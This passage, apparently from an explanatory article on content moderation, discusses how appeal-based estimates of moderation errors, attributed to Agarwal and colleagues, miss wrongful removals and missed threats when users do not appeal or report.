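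Both bounds also depend on users challenging decisions. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method gives less protection to groups who appeal less, and that it can't show whether a platform discriminates. If B gives up on an appeal because B struggles to write in the platform's language, B's wrongful removal stays among the 96,000. If A is afraid to report B again, the threat that the moderator missed stays out of the 11,000.
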